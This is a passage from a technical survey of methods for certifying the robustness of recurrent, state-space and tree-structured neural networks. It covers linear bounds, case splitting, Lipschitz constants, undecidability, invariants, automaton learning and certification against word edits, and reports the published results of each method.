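In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that change several frames at once, and allowed every frame to vary. They found that this makes linear relaxations less precise, so they designed a new kind of enclosing set, InterZono, which certified up to 2.18 times as many inputs as zonotopes did. They describe RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against such attacks, although the backward bound in POPQORN already allows all frames to vary. RNN-Guard also trains networks to be easier to certify, which raised the share of inputs certified against multi-frame attacks by 15 to 68 percentage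 points over other training methods.

DeepPrism, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2025, works with the solid between the upper and lower planes. The ranges of x and y fix the solid's four sides, and its volume is the area of the base times the distance between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism finds both planes with one linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of this central distance and the tilt of each plane, measured by how far the plane's corners lie above or below its centre. The tilt term stands in for the solid's surface area.

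Most of the improvement probably comes from a new preference for flatter planes, which may fit the surface slightly worse on average but have less extreme highest and lowest values. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to treating the planes as a pair, but each term in their formula is the sum of one part for the upper plane and one for the lower. No constraint links the two, so solving for them separately would give the same result. Minimizing the volume is also nearly the same as minimizing the total distance at many sampled points, which Prover already does.

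### How much do the best verifiers certify?

Lin and colleagues tested three of the verifiers on 100 handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.012 to every pixel and a limit of 120 seconds per digit. All three used a single plane for each bound.

| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
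| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism is clearly the best of the three in this test. Its result drops by 30 percentage points when the number of frames rises from four to seven, even though both networks take in the same 784 pixels. Certification is easier here for wider networks and harder for those with more layers.

However, the comparison leaves out Prover's averaged planes. In tests by Ryou and colleagues on a two-layer LSTM with four frames and changes of up to 0.013, Prover certified 39% of the digits with single planes and 89% with averaged planes. DeepPrism can also combine several planes, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between their planes and Prover's then matters much less. They found that dividing the rectangle more finely helped more. For a two-layer LSTM and changes of up to 0.014, DeepPrism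 certified 72% of the digits with four triangles and 96% with 16 small rectangles, but the rectangles took more than twice as long.

DeepPrism's lead over Prover is also smaller on data other than images. On short spoken commands with added noise 100 decibels quieter than the signal, Prover certified 44% and DeepPrism 46%. On recordings of spoken digits with noise at −90 decibels, Prover certified 86% and DeepPrism 88%. The lead was larger on film reviews, where the changes affect the lists of numbers that represent the words. At the smallest change tested, Prover certified 77% and DeepPrism 84%.

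Speech is harder to verify because software first converts the sound wave into the strengths of different frequencies. Ryou and colleagues included this conversion in the proof, using linear bounds for its squares and logarithms. When they replaced those bounds with intervals, the share of spoken digits that Prover certified with single planes fell from 70% to 20% for noise at −80 decibels. As in the rotation example, the intervals discard the relations between the numbers.

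### Splitting a neuron at zero

Better planes reduce the gap between a curve and its bounds, whereas Lin and Hong remove the gap where it does the most harm, by adapting the case split from feedforward verification. They start from POPQORN's bounds. If these are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron at a particular step whose range before activation includes both negative and positive numbers. It splits that range at zero and recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both cases. It certifies the input only if both cases succeed.

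Their example has two such neurons, one at the first step with range [−0.04, 0.09] and one at the second with range [−0.02, 0.05]. With the lines that Lin and Hong use, the gap is about 0.028 for the first neuron and 0.014 for the second, and the first gap also passes through the recurrent weights. Before any split, the correct class scores at least 0.18, but another class might reach 0.21. Splitting the first neuron changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive case, and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case. The correct class wins in both cases, so the second neuron does not need to be split.

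Splitting every candidate would make the number of cases grow exponentially, so the verifier ranks candidates by their estimated contribution to the score of the correct class. It keeps the top five and splits earlier steps first, because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens the later ones. For the smooth curves in LSTMs, the verifier splits at the point that leaves the smallest total area between the curve and its bounds, since zero is not always the best place to split.

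Lin and Hong tested the method on the first 50 inputs of each dataset. For each input, they increased ε in increments of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could certify the input at that value. With tanh and 64 hidden units, splitting certified 30 of 50 photographs presented as 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 presented as 32 steps. For pen strokes, it certified 9 of 50 at 30 steps and 6 of 50 at 45. For LSTMs with eight units, it certified 38 of the 49 digits on which the original bounds had failed at two steps, and 15 of 50 at seven.

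These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a rescue may mean that the certified radius grew by only 0.001. The decline with length is more informative. A few splits remove a smaller share of the total error when more steps contribute to it.

### Bounding the sensitivity of the whole network

Hamelbeck and Schiffer take a different approach, which does not enclose the outputs for a particular input. They compute one number L for the unrolled network, a Lipschitz constant, such that

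‖f(v′) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖v′ − v‖ for all v and v′.

Here v contains the entire input sequence and the initial hidden state. A network with L = 2 can at most double the size of any disturbance. For a classifier, such a bound on the difference between two scores would give a certificate. If the correct class leads by 0.6 and L is 2 for that difference, no change smaller than 0.3 can let the other class overtake it.

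The method uses the fact that the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so when the input changes, the output changes in the same direction by no more than the input did. For each neuron at each step, this gives an inequality that involves products of changes. A solver for semidefinite programs, which are optimization problems whose best solution can be computed efficiently, looks for the smallest L that follows from a weighted sum of these inequalities. The method measures changes by straight-line distance, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the rotation example would cause no growth.

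They trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in a simulated system of three tanks and computed L for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. To check how tight the bounds were, they searched for pairs of inputs that make the network's outputs move apart as much as possible. For a single step, the bound on L was less than 1% above the largest value found, and for long sequences it was about 30% above. Ten million random pairs gave much lower values, so random testing alone would have made the networks look safer than they are.

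An excess of 30% after 100 steps is small compared with the errors in the LSTM experiments, but the task was easier. The networks had no gates, and training continued until the recurrent weights could only shrink differences in the state, so the effects of old disturbances faded. The bound applies only to the last output, so a guarantee for the whole sequence requires a separate calculation for each length. Restricting the inputs to their normal range improved the bounds by only 1.1%. Including the initial state is useful for control systems that frequently restart their model, because the networks were most sensitive to disturbances shortly after a restart.

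### Short sequences and newer designs

The sequences in most of these experiments are very short. The DeepPrism comparison splits a single picture into four or seven frames. Four frames barely test an LSTM's memory, which is meant for information that matters many steps later. Speech is more realistic, and the spoken digits that Ryou and colleagues used had 14.7 frames on average. They also verified a network with four layers of 256 LSTM units that recognizes activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. Still, handwritten digits remain the main test and the only one shared by all the LSTM verifiers with published comparisons. Even there, the percentages are hard to compare between papers because each team trains its own networks.

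Some newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba and other state-space models, avoid part of the difficulty. Like an LSTM, they carry a fixed-size state through a long text, but they update it by a linear rule whose multipliers may depend on the current input. Researchers have begun to work on verifying these models; in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) study when plain interval arithmetic stays useful regardless of input length.

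Their answer depends on the multipliers. In Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified gated network, each number in the state is updated separately with its own multiplier, which is never negative, so its largest old value always leads to its largest new one. Once the verifier has ranges for the multipliers and inputs at each step, the recurrence adds no further error. Other state-space models use complex numbers as multipliers, which rotate a pair of ordinary numbers while stretching or shrinking it. Xie and Alanwar show that boxes can then grow without limit even if every part of the state shrinks, as in the rotation example with the factor 0.8. Replacing each box with a disk solves the problem because a disk looks the same after a rotation, and the resulting bound on the radius is at most π/2 times too large.

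A network can be inaccurate even when the enclosing sets match its recurrence well. In one task, Xie and Alanwar included their certificate in the training objective. Small minGRU models stayed above 80% accuracy on unaltered inputs in every training run, while Mamba fell below 78% in two of three runs.

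## Can a property be proved for sequences of any length?

Unrolling gives a proof for one length at a time, so checking every length this way would never finish. Many recurrent networks have no fixed limit on sequence length. A spam filter receives messages of any length, and a controller runs until somebody switches it off. A proof that covers every length has to be about the update rule itself.

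### A network that runs a program

No algorithm can decide such questions for all recurrent networks. This follows from a theorem in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), which shows that a recurrent network with fractional weights and exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The simulation takes time proportional to the machine's running time, and a single network with about 1,000 units can run any program.

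A network with a fixed number of units can have unlimited memory because a single number can have unlimited digits. Suppose the network needs a stack of bits, where it can add or remove a bit only at the top. It can store the whole stack as one number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 in the stack and the digit 3 for each 1. Let σ be the activation function that leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and cuts off everything outside that range. Then the network can

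- read the top bit: b = σ(4q − 2)
- add a bit b: q′ = q/4 + (2b + 1)/4
- remove the top bit b: q′ = 4q − (2b + 1).

If the top bit is 1, q is at least 3/4 and the first formula gives 1. If the top bit is 0, q is less than 1/2 and the formula gives 0. Neurons can compute all three formulas, and two stacks can replace the tape of a Turing machine.

Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program, one can build a recurrent network that simulates it and whose output rises to 1 when the program stops. So no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether the output ever exceeds 1/2. Therefore, no verifier for unbounded runs can be both sound and complete for all recurrent networks, although many networks may still be easy to verify.

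Bollig proves a similar result for networks that classify strings, with ReLUs in the hidden layer and a sigmoid at the output. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether some string scores at least 1/2. The proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter just read. It was already known that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether some string brings it to a final state with at least a given probability.

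The network stores the probability of each state in one hidden unit. Bollig rearranges the machine so that only one letter leads into each state. Each unit adds up the incoming probabilities, adds 1 if its letter has just arrived, and subtracts 1. If its letter has arrived, the two ones cancel. Otherwise the result is at most zero, and the ReLU outputs zero.

### Precision, activation and time

Both proofs need exact arithmetic. In the stack example, each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant digits, can hold a stack of only about 26 bits. (Weights with infinitely many digits would make networks even more powerful than Turing machines, as Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, showed, but no computer can store them.)

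If every number has a fixed number of bits, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, and a program could in principle check all the reachable ones. But 128 hidden units with 32 bits each have 2^4096 possible states. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) worked out how hard it is, under various restrictions, to decide whether any input makes a given state-space model accept. Their results for models that update each number in the state separately, as Mamba does, are as follows.

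| Precision | Sequence length | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any | No |
| Grows with the logarithm of the length | Any | No |
| Fixed number of bits | Any | Yes, but PSPACE-complete |
| Exact | Up to a given limit | Yes, but NP-complete or harder |

With a length limit, the problem is NP-complete if we measure computing time against the limit itself. If we measure it against the number of digits needed to write the limit, the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are harder than NP-complete ones.

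Logarithmic precision is enough for undecidability. In the proof, the input lists the steps of a machine with two counters. The model's state stores the counters and updates them by adding or subtracting 1, while the rest of the model checks that every step is legal. After a million steps, a counter is at most a million, which takes only 20 bits. Fixed precision makes the question decidable, but not easy. Alsmann and Lange show that if such a model accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model and the number of bits, but this limit is far too large for unrolling.

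Changing the activation function helps if the new function restricts the state to finitely many values. Units that output only 0 or 1 do this, but ReLUs do not. Making the recurrence linear does not help, since the models in the table already have a linear recurrence.

### Invariants

Undecidability rules out a method that always succeeds, but verifiers can still search for proofs in particular cases. The usual tool is an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Programmers have long used invariants to reason about loops.

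Take a network with one hidden unit that starts at h = 0 and computes

h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), with x between 0 and 1.

The statement "h is at most 2" is an invariant. It holds at the start, because 0 is less than 2. If h is at most 2 before a step, then 0.5h + x is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2, so h′ is also at most 2. These two checks prove the bound for sequences of any length, and the second involves only one step, so it is a feedforward problem.

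A smaller upper bound such as 1.9 fails the second check, because 0.5·1.9 + 1 = 1.95. The statement is false in this case, since five steps with x = 1 take the state above 1.9. But a failed check does not always mean that the statement is false, because the state before the step may satisfy the proposed invariant even though the network can never reach it.

The form of the invariant also matters. In the earlier example of a state that rotates and shrinks, a disk around zero gives an invariant, but a square box does not.

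### How Jacoby, Barrett and Katz find bounds

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, automated the search for invariants in networks with ReLUs. They call the stored values "memory units" and look for bounds on them that grow in proportion to time. Their running example has one unit, v = ReLU(m + x), where m is the value of v from the previous step and x lies between −3 and 3. The goal is to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps.

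1. Guess a bound. The memory starts at zero, so the method proposes m ≤ α(t − 1) at step t, for some number α. Suppose it tries α = 3.
2. Replace the recurrence. The method turns m into an ordinary input that can take any value within the bound, and adds t as another input. The result is a feedforward network of almost the same size as the original, however many steps the property covers.
3. Check the guess. At t = 1 the bound is zero, which is correct. A feedforward verifier then looks for a case in which m ≤ 3(t − 1) but v > 3t. There is none, so the bound is an invariant.
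4. Check the property. The verifier looks for a case within the first five steps in which v is at least 16. Since m is at most 12 at the fifth step, v is at most 15, and the property holds.
5. Adjust α if a check fails. If the guess is not an invariant, the method raises α. If the guess is an invariant but does not prove the property, the method lowers α.

The search is harder when several memory units are in the same layer, because each bound may depend on the others. In one example, a bound of zero on the second unit is too low, but raising it to 2(t − 1) invalidates the first unit's bound of 8(t − 1), which relied on the bound of zero. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a solver for linear constraints with integer variables to choose all the bounds in a layer together. These constraints cover every time step but only one layer at a time, and solving them was never the slowest part in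 the experiments.

The method avoids the computation that unrolling requires, but the user must still choose a maximum number of steps in advance. Its bounds also start at zero and grow with time, so they cannot express a fixed limit on the state. For h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), the smallest α that works is 1. The resulting bound proves that h is at most 2.5 only for the first four steps, whereas the constant bound of 2 proves it for every step.

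### Speed and failures

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognize which of 20 people is speaking. On one small network with at most 180 steps, the method took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool by Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

They then trained six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons but only two to eight memory units. They tried to prove 2,850 properties, one for each combination of network, input (25 in total) and maximum number of steps (from 2 to 20). The method proved 1,919 of them (67%) and was inconclusive for the other 931. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. The numbers of inputs certified, out of 25, were as follows.

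| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two networks with at most two memory units per layer account for 950 of the 1,919 proofs. With eight units in one layer, the method fails almost completely after a few steps. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the bounds keep growing with time while the real values usually do not. An inconclusive result may mean that the network is vulnerable or that a proof needs a different kind of invariant.

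The questions were also easier than full robustness for real speech. Each input repeated the same 40 numbers at every step, apart from changes of up to 0.01. A proof only had to show that the runner-up could not overtake the chosen speaker, so a third speaker could still do so.

### Bounds that settle

Newer designs with linear recurrences allow a more direct calculation. Suppose a state h follows h′ = ah + u, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and u lies within r of a central value c. Interval bounds on h then approach a range with centre c/(1 − a) and radius r/(1 − a), and once the state is in this range, it stays there. With a = 0.5 and u between 0 and 1, the centre and radius are both 1, so the range is 0 to 2, as found above.

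Xie and Alanwar extend this calculation to several layers and to Mamba and minGRU, in which the multiplier a depends on the input. They consider a film review preceded by any number of copies of an irrelevant text, with small changes allowed everywhere, which can differ between copies. One certificate covers every number of copies, including zero, but for ordinarily trained models it succeeded on at most 0.5% of the reviews, even when the changes were tiny. A weaker certificate succeeded on 84–93.5%, but it covers only the limit of infinitely many copies, not any finite number.

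The results were much better in the training experiment described earlier, which used the stronger certificate. For a small minGRU model with a limit on how slowly it could forget, the certificate held for any number of copies on 72.2% of the reviews, even when any of the words were replaced by listed synonyms. But the model was stable partly because it forgot the review. After 4,096 neutral words, Xie and Alanwar could not detect any effect of the review on the model's output. The certificates also don't cover arbitrary preceding text. An extension to every text made up of words from a small set worked for many reviews when the set contained one word, but for none when it contained eight.

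For LSTMs, the same approach can fail even when the network is stable. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose true states stay within a range proportional to the size of the input changes. But interval bounds on the hidden state grow to a width of at least 0.94, however small the changes are. It is an open question whether another kind of set with a fixed-size description would work for all gated networks.

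### Learning an automaton

If the inputs are symbols from a finite alphabet, another approach is to replace the network with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule that sets the next state from the current state and the symbol it reads. The automaton accepts a string if it is in one of certain states after reading the last symbol. Software can check exactly whether a second automaton accepts every string, of any length, that the first one accepts. The second automaton can serve as the specification, for example that every opening tag in a document must eventually be followed by a matching closing tag.

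The usual way to obtain the first automaton is Angluin's L* algorithm from 1987, which uses two kinds of queries. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, by running the network on it. L* treats two prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation for which the network accepts one string and rejects the other. Once L* has a consistent automaton, an equivalence query checks whether the automaton and the network agree on all strings. If they don't, the query must return a string on which they disagree, which L* uses to improve the automaton.

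If a finite automaton matches the network exactly and every query is answered correctly, L* finds the smallest such automaton after a moderate number of queries. But there is no general way to answer an equivalence query about a recurrent network, and the network may not match any finite automaton.

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav answered these queries with a second approximation, which they built by grouping the network's hidden states. If the two approximations disagree on a string, running the network shows which one is wrong. The method stops when they agree, but both could still be wrong about the same string. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues note in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that Weiss and co-authors acknowledged this. The method is useful for finding misclassified strings but does not prove anything about the network.

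Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the specification to guide the learning. Whenever L* proposes an automaton, their method checks whether the automaton accepts a string that the specification forbids. If so, the method runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts the string, this is a genuine error; otherwise the automaton is wrong and L* improves it. If the automaton satisfies the specification, the method draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If the sample contains such a string, the method returns it to L*. Otherwise, the method reports that the property holds.

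### What random strings can guarantee

An error found this way is certain, because the method has run the network on the string that shows it. A report that the property holds means only that, with confidence at least 1 − γ, the probability of drawing a random string that the network accepts and the specification forbids is below ε. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both γ and ε to 0.0005.

The required number of samples follows from a short calculation. If the network and the automaton disagreed in the relevant way on at least a share ε of random strings, m independent samples would all miss the disagreement with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since the method may repeat the test many times, it halves the permitted probability of a mistake each time, so that the total stays below γ. After n earlier tests, it needs

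m = (1/ε)·(ln(1/γ) + (n + 1)·ln 2)

samples, or about 16,600 strings for the first test.

This guarantee depends on how the strings are drawn. The sampler picks letters at random and stops after each one with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, fewer than one in 20,000 samples is longer than 1,000 letters. The network could misclassify all of these long strings and the guarantee would still hold. So it is not a proof for sequences of any length, and it offers little protection against someone who deliberately searches for a string the network misclassifies.

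In tests with 138 specifications for 30 LSTM networks, the method was better at finding errors quickly than at finding all of them.

| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time | Average length of the error | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Learn an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
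| Let the specification guide learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found errors for at least 13 specifications where the guided method found none. But short errors are easier to understand, and the automaton can show how to extend them. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the string *abcee*, and *abce* formed a loop in the automaton. Every string made by repeating the loop, up to 100 times, was also an error. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such patterns for 81 of the 109 errors.

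### Controllers that act on their surroundings

A controller's output affects what it observes next, so a verifier has to analyse the network and its environment together. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study recurrent controllers in piecewise-linear systems. They show that verifying properties over a fixed number of steps is decidable, but verifying properties such as "always" and "eventually" over unlimited time is undecidable in general.

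To prove that a property always holds, verifiers search for an invariant in two ways. One search starts from the initial states and keeps adding the states reachable in one more step until nothing new appears. The other starts from all conceivable states and applies the update until only safe states remain. For h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x) with x at most 1, the first search never ends, because the upper limit on h rises from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. If h is at most 10 initially, the second search lowers the limit to 6, 4, 3 and then 2.5. This proves that h is at most 2.5 from the fourth step on, and the verifier can check the earlier steps separately.

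One way to disprove that an event eventually happens is to find a run that returns to an earlier combination of physical state and hidden state before the event has occurred. The system can then repeat that loop forever without the event ever happening.

Hosseini and colleagues proved that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. The verification runs took 5 to 12 seconds. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, two of the four verification runs reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. The team replaced the sines and cosines in the equations of motion with functions made of straight pieces, so the proofs apply to this approximation of the physics.

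For a simulated moon lander over ten steps, the exact method took 396 to 553 seconds, while an earlier method that also avoids unrolling took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds. For more than five steps, the unrolling tool by Akintunde and colleagues could not finish within 10,000 seconds.

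## How are tree-structured networks and changes to text certified?

A recurrent network processes a sentence from left to right, whereas a recursive network follows the sentence's grammar. In "not a good film", a parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) groups "good" with "film", then adds "a", then "not". Each word starts as a list of numbers, its word vector. The network combines the vectors for "good" and "film" into one vector for the phrase, combines that with the vector for "a", and combines the result with the vector for "not" at the root of the tree. A classifier then turns the root's vector into a score for each label.

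### One unit at every node

In the simplest design, the unit at each node computes

h = tanh(W_L h_left + W_R h_right + b)

from the vectors of its two children. A sentence of n words uses this unit, with the same weights, n − 1 times. If the tree stays fixed, one can unroll the network along it and bound the result much as for a sequence.

Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, replaced this unit with an LSTM that has a separate forget gate for each child. With two children, it computes

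c = i ⊙ u + f_left ⊙ c_left + f_right ⊙ c_right

h = o ⊙ tanh(c),

where u is the candidate memory. The gates depend on the hidden states of both children, or on the word vector at a leaf. The network can therefore keep what it has stored about a verb phrase, for example, and discard most of what it has stored about the noun phrase next to it. For a verifier, the second child adds a fourth product to the three in an LSTM step.

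The Tree-LSTM correctly classified 51.0% of sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, compared with 46.4% for an ordinary LSTM and 49.1% for one that reads the sentence in both directions.

### Why a ball of small changes does not suit text

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but text changes in discrete steps, as when a writer replaces, deletes or repeats a word. A verifier such as POPQORN can still check a ball around a word vector, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any word.

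La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried this approach in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. In a few cases the certified ball was larger than the whole space of word vectors, which proves that replacing the word can't change the label. But the balls shrank quickly as the vectors used more numbers per word. For convolutional networks on film reviews, the average certified radius fell from 28% of the space's diameter with five numbers per word to 0.2% with 100.

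Deletions and repetitions cause a further problem because they change the length of the input. Deleting one word moves every later word forward by one position, so the two texts look almost entirely different when compared position by position. In a tree, deleting a word also removes a node, and repeating a word adds one.

### Replacing words with similar words

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered only word replacements in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They allowed an attacker to replace every word in a text with any of up to eight similar words, which gives the median film review in their data 10^31 versions. Their method avoids listing these versions by drawing the smallest box around the vectors of each word's permitted replacements and passing the boxes through the network by interval arithmetic.

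These bounds are useless for networks trained in the ordinary way, so Jia and colleagues also trained networks to keep the worst-case bound low. The table below gives the results on 1,000 reviews. In each row, the true share of reviews that a network classifies correctly in every version lies between the two figures.

| Network and training | Certified | Correct despite an attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 0.0% | 6.9% |
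| LSTM, with random replacements added to the training data | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| LSTM, trained on the bound | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Convolutional, trained on the bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The bounds are tight for the networks trained on them, but this training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

Jia and colleagues found that a simpler defence, giving similar words the same vector, fails because chains of similar words connect words with opposite meanings. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 would fall into one group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Some words listed as similar are also imperfect substitutes. In one attack, "worst" became "toughest" and "bad" became "wicked", which a reader might not take as the same criticism.

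The LSTM did worse than the convolutional network, and Jia and colleagues suspected that interval errors build up over its many steps. To test whether an LSTM could be certified at all on a task that needs memory, they trained one to tell whether the first and last words of made-up sequences of 3 to 10 words were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, so interval bounds can stay tight while a network retains information, if it is trained to keep them tight. But the LSTM had to retain only one word across at most eight others, and it needed 50 rounds of ordinary training before the certified training began.

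### Counting edited sentences

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended certification to edits that change a text's length. Its method, ARC, lets the user describe the permitted edits in a small language. Each edit has a rule for where it applies and a rule for what it puts there, and the user sets how often it may occur. For example, one edit might delete "to" or "the", and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". No two edits may overlap, so an attacker cannot replace a word and then duplicate the replacement.

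If each of these two edits may occur at most once, "to the movie" has nine versions, because there are three choices for the deletion (nothing, "to" or "the") and three for the last word.

The number of versions grows quickly with the number of edits. A sentence of 20 different words, each with two synonyms, has 138,571 versions if up to two duplications and two replacements are allowed. With exactly five of each edit, it has about 1.5 billion. Running the network on all of them would be possible for one sentence, but not for a whole test set or at every step of training.

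### How ARC reuses its work

Many versions begin with the same words, and an LSTM's state after those words is the same whatever follows. ARC therefore groups the states by how much of the original sentence the network has dealt with and which edits it has used so far. For "to the movie", the groups contain the states after reading these words:

| Original words dealt with | No edit | One deletion | One replacement | One of each |
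|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | to | (nothing) | – | – |
| to the | to the | the; to | – | – |
| to the movie | to the movie | the movie; to movie | to the film; to the movies | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

ARC can build each group from earlier ones in at most a few ways. To get the states in the second row with one deletion, it can keep "the" and feed it to the LSTM from the state in which "to" is already missing, or delete "the" and copy the state after "to". The last row contains all nine versions.

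Grouping avoids repeated work, but the groups would still become enormous, so ARC replaces each one with the smallest box that contains its states. It also encloses the vectors of "film" and "movies" in a box, and computes the next box by interval arithmetic. With up to two duplications and two replacements, the 20-word sentence needs nine boxes per position, or about 180 in total. With up to five of each, it needs about 720. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the final boxes, the network classifies every version of the sentence correctly.

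Putting several groups into one box loosens the bounds further. If one group of states lies between 1 and 2 and another between 10 and 12, the box for both runs from 1 to 12. Zhang and colleagues train the network to keep the resulting error small, as Jia and colleagues did.

### From sentences to trees

For a Tree-LSTM, ARC computes boxes for each node instead of each position, working upwards from the leaves.

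1. At a leaf, a replacement gives a box around the vectors of the word's synonyms.
2. A duplication turns the leaf into a small tree with two copies of the word, so ARC combines the leaf's state with itself.
3. At a higher node, ARC divides the edits between the two children in every possible way. If the phrase contains one deletion and one replacement, both may be on the left, both on the right, or one on each side. ARC computes a box for each of these four cases and encloses them all in a larger one.
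4. If an edit deletes one child, the other child moves up and takes the parent's place. ARC adds the remaining child's box to the parent's. The same happens when a whole phrase consists of words that the edits may delete, provided that the limit on deletions is high enough.

Trees take more computation than sequences because of the division in step 3. If the limits on the edits are 2 and 2, the amount of computation grows with the square of their product instead of the product itself.

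### How many sentences can ARC certify?

Zhang and colleagues tested Tree-LSTMs on the five-grade film sentences, with up to two edits of each kind. For comparison, they trained other Tree-LSTMs on examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose damaging edits. They also ran each network on every version of every sentence to find the true share of sentences for which it was right on all versions. The last two columns of the table give this share.

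| Permitted edits | Certified with ARC training | Always right, ARC training | Always right, HotFlip training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete common words, use synonyms | 30.9% | 41.9% | 38.4% |
| Duplicate words, use synonyms | 17.1% | 37.6% | 29.0% |
| Delete common words, duplicate words | 19.2% | 40.0% | 32.1% |

ARC training made the networks more robust but lowered their accuracy on unaltered sentences from 50.3% to about 46%. For networks trained without it, ARC certified at most 4.1% of the sentences, and none when the edits included duplication.

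However, the proofs miss many sentences on which the Tree-LSTM is in fact robust. When the edits include duplication, ARC certifies fewer than half of them. For ordinary LSTMs, which had to choose between only two grades, it certified more than 90%. The corresponding certified shares were 72.5%, 58.7% and 69.4% of all sentences. (The second figure was 55.4% in 2021. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, corrected it after finding that the program had included some cases with three duplications.)

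With five grades, the correct label has to outscore more alternatives, which may explain part of the difference. Training may explain more of it. Zhang and colleagues gave the worst-case bound a weight of 0.5 to 1 when they trained LSTMs, but only 0.05 to 0.1 for Tree-LSTMs, so training penalized large boxes less in the Tree-LSTMs.

Comparisons with earlier methods are available only for sequences. On long film reviews with up to two replacements, a bidirectional LSTM trained with ARC had 71.0% certified accuracy, compared with 64.8% for one trained with Jia and colleagues' method, which was trained for the harder task of handling any number of replacements. A network trained with a third method, ASCC, was right under every allowed replacement on 80.8% of the reviews, compared with 78.2% for the ARC-trained network, but ARC could not certify the ASCC network on any review.

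POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, while ARC took 0.17 seconds. On a network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% of 100 sentences and crashed on 45%, while ARC certified 67%. On an ordinary network, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC certified 5%. ARC's simple boxes are therefore a good choice only if one can train the network to suit them.

### Edit distance

Later work often limits the number of edits instead of listing which ones are permitted. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

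*RS-Del* (2023) certifies this distance by voting. It deletes each element of the input with probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times. Two texts that are r edits apart look the same if the deletions remove every difference, which has a probability of at least p^r. If a label wins a share μ of the votes on the original text, it wins at least μ − 1 + p^r on the edited one. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the label keeps a majority of at least 54% after five edits, but its guaranteed share falls to 48% after six. Because μ is estimated from random samples, the certificate holds only with a stated probability. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses random changes of this kind for text classification. In its proof, the worst r edits are always replacements, because a replacement leaves an unmatched word in both texts.

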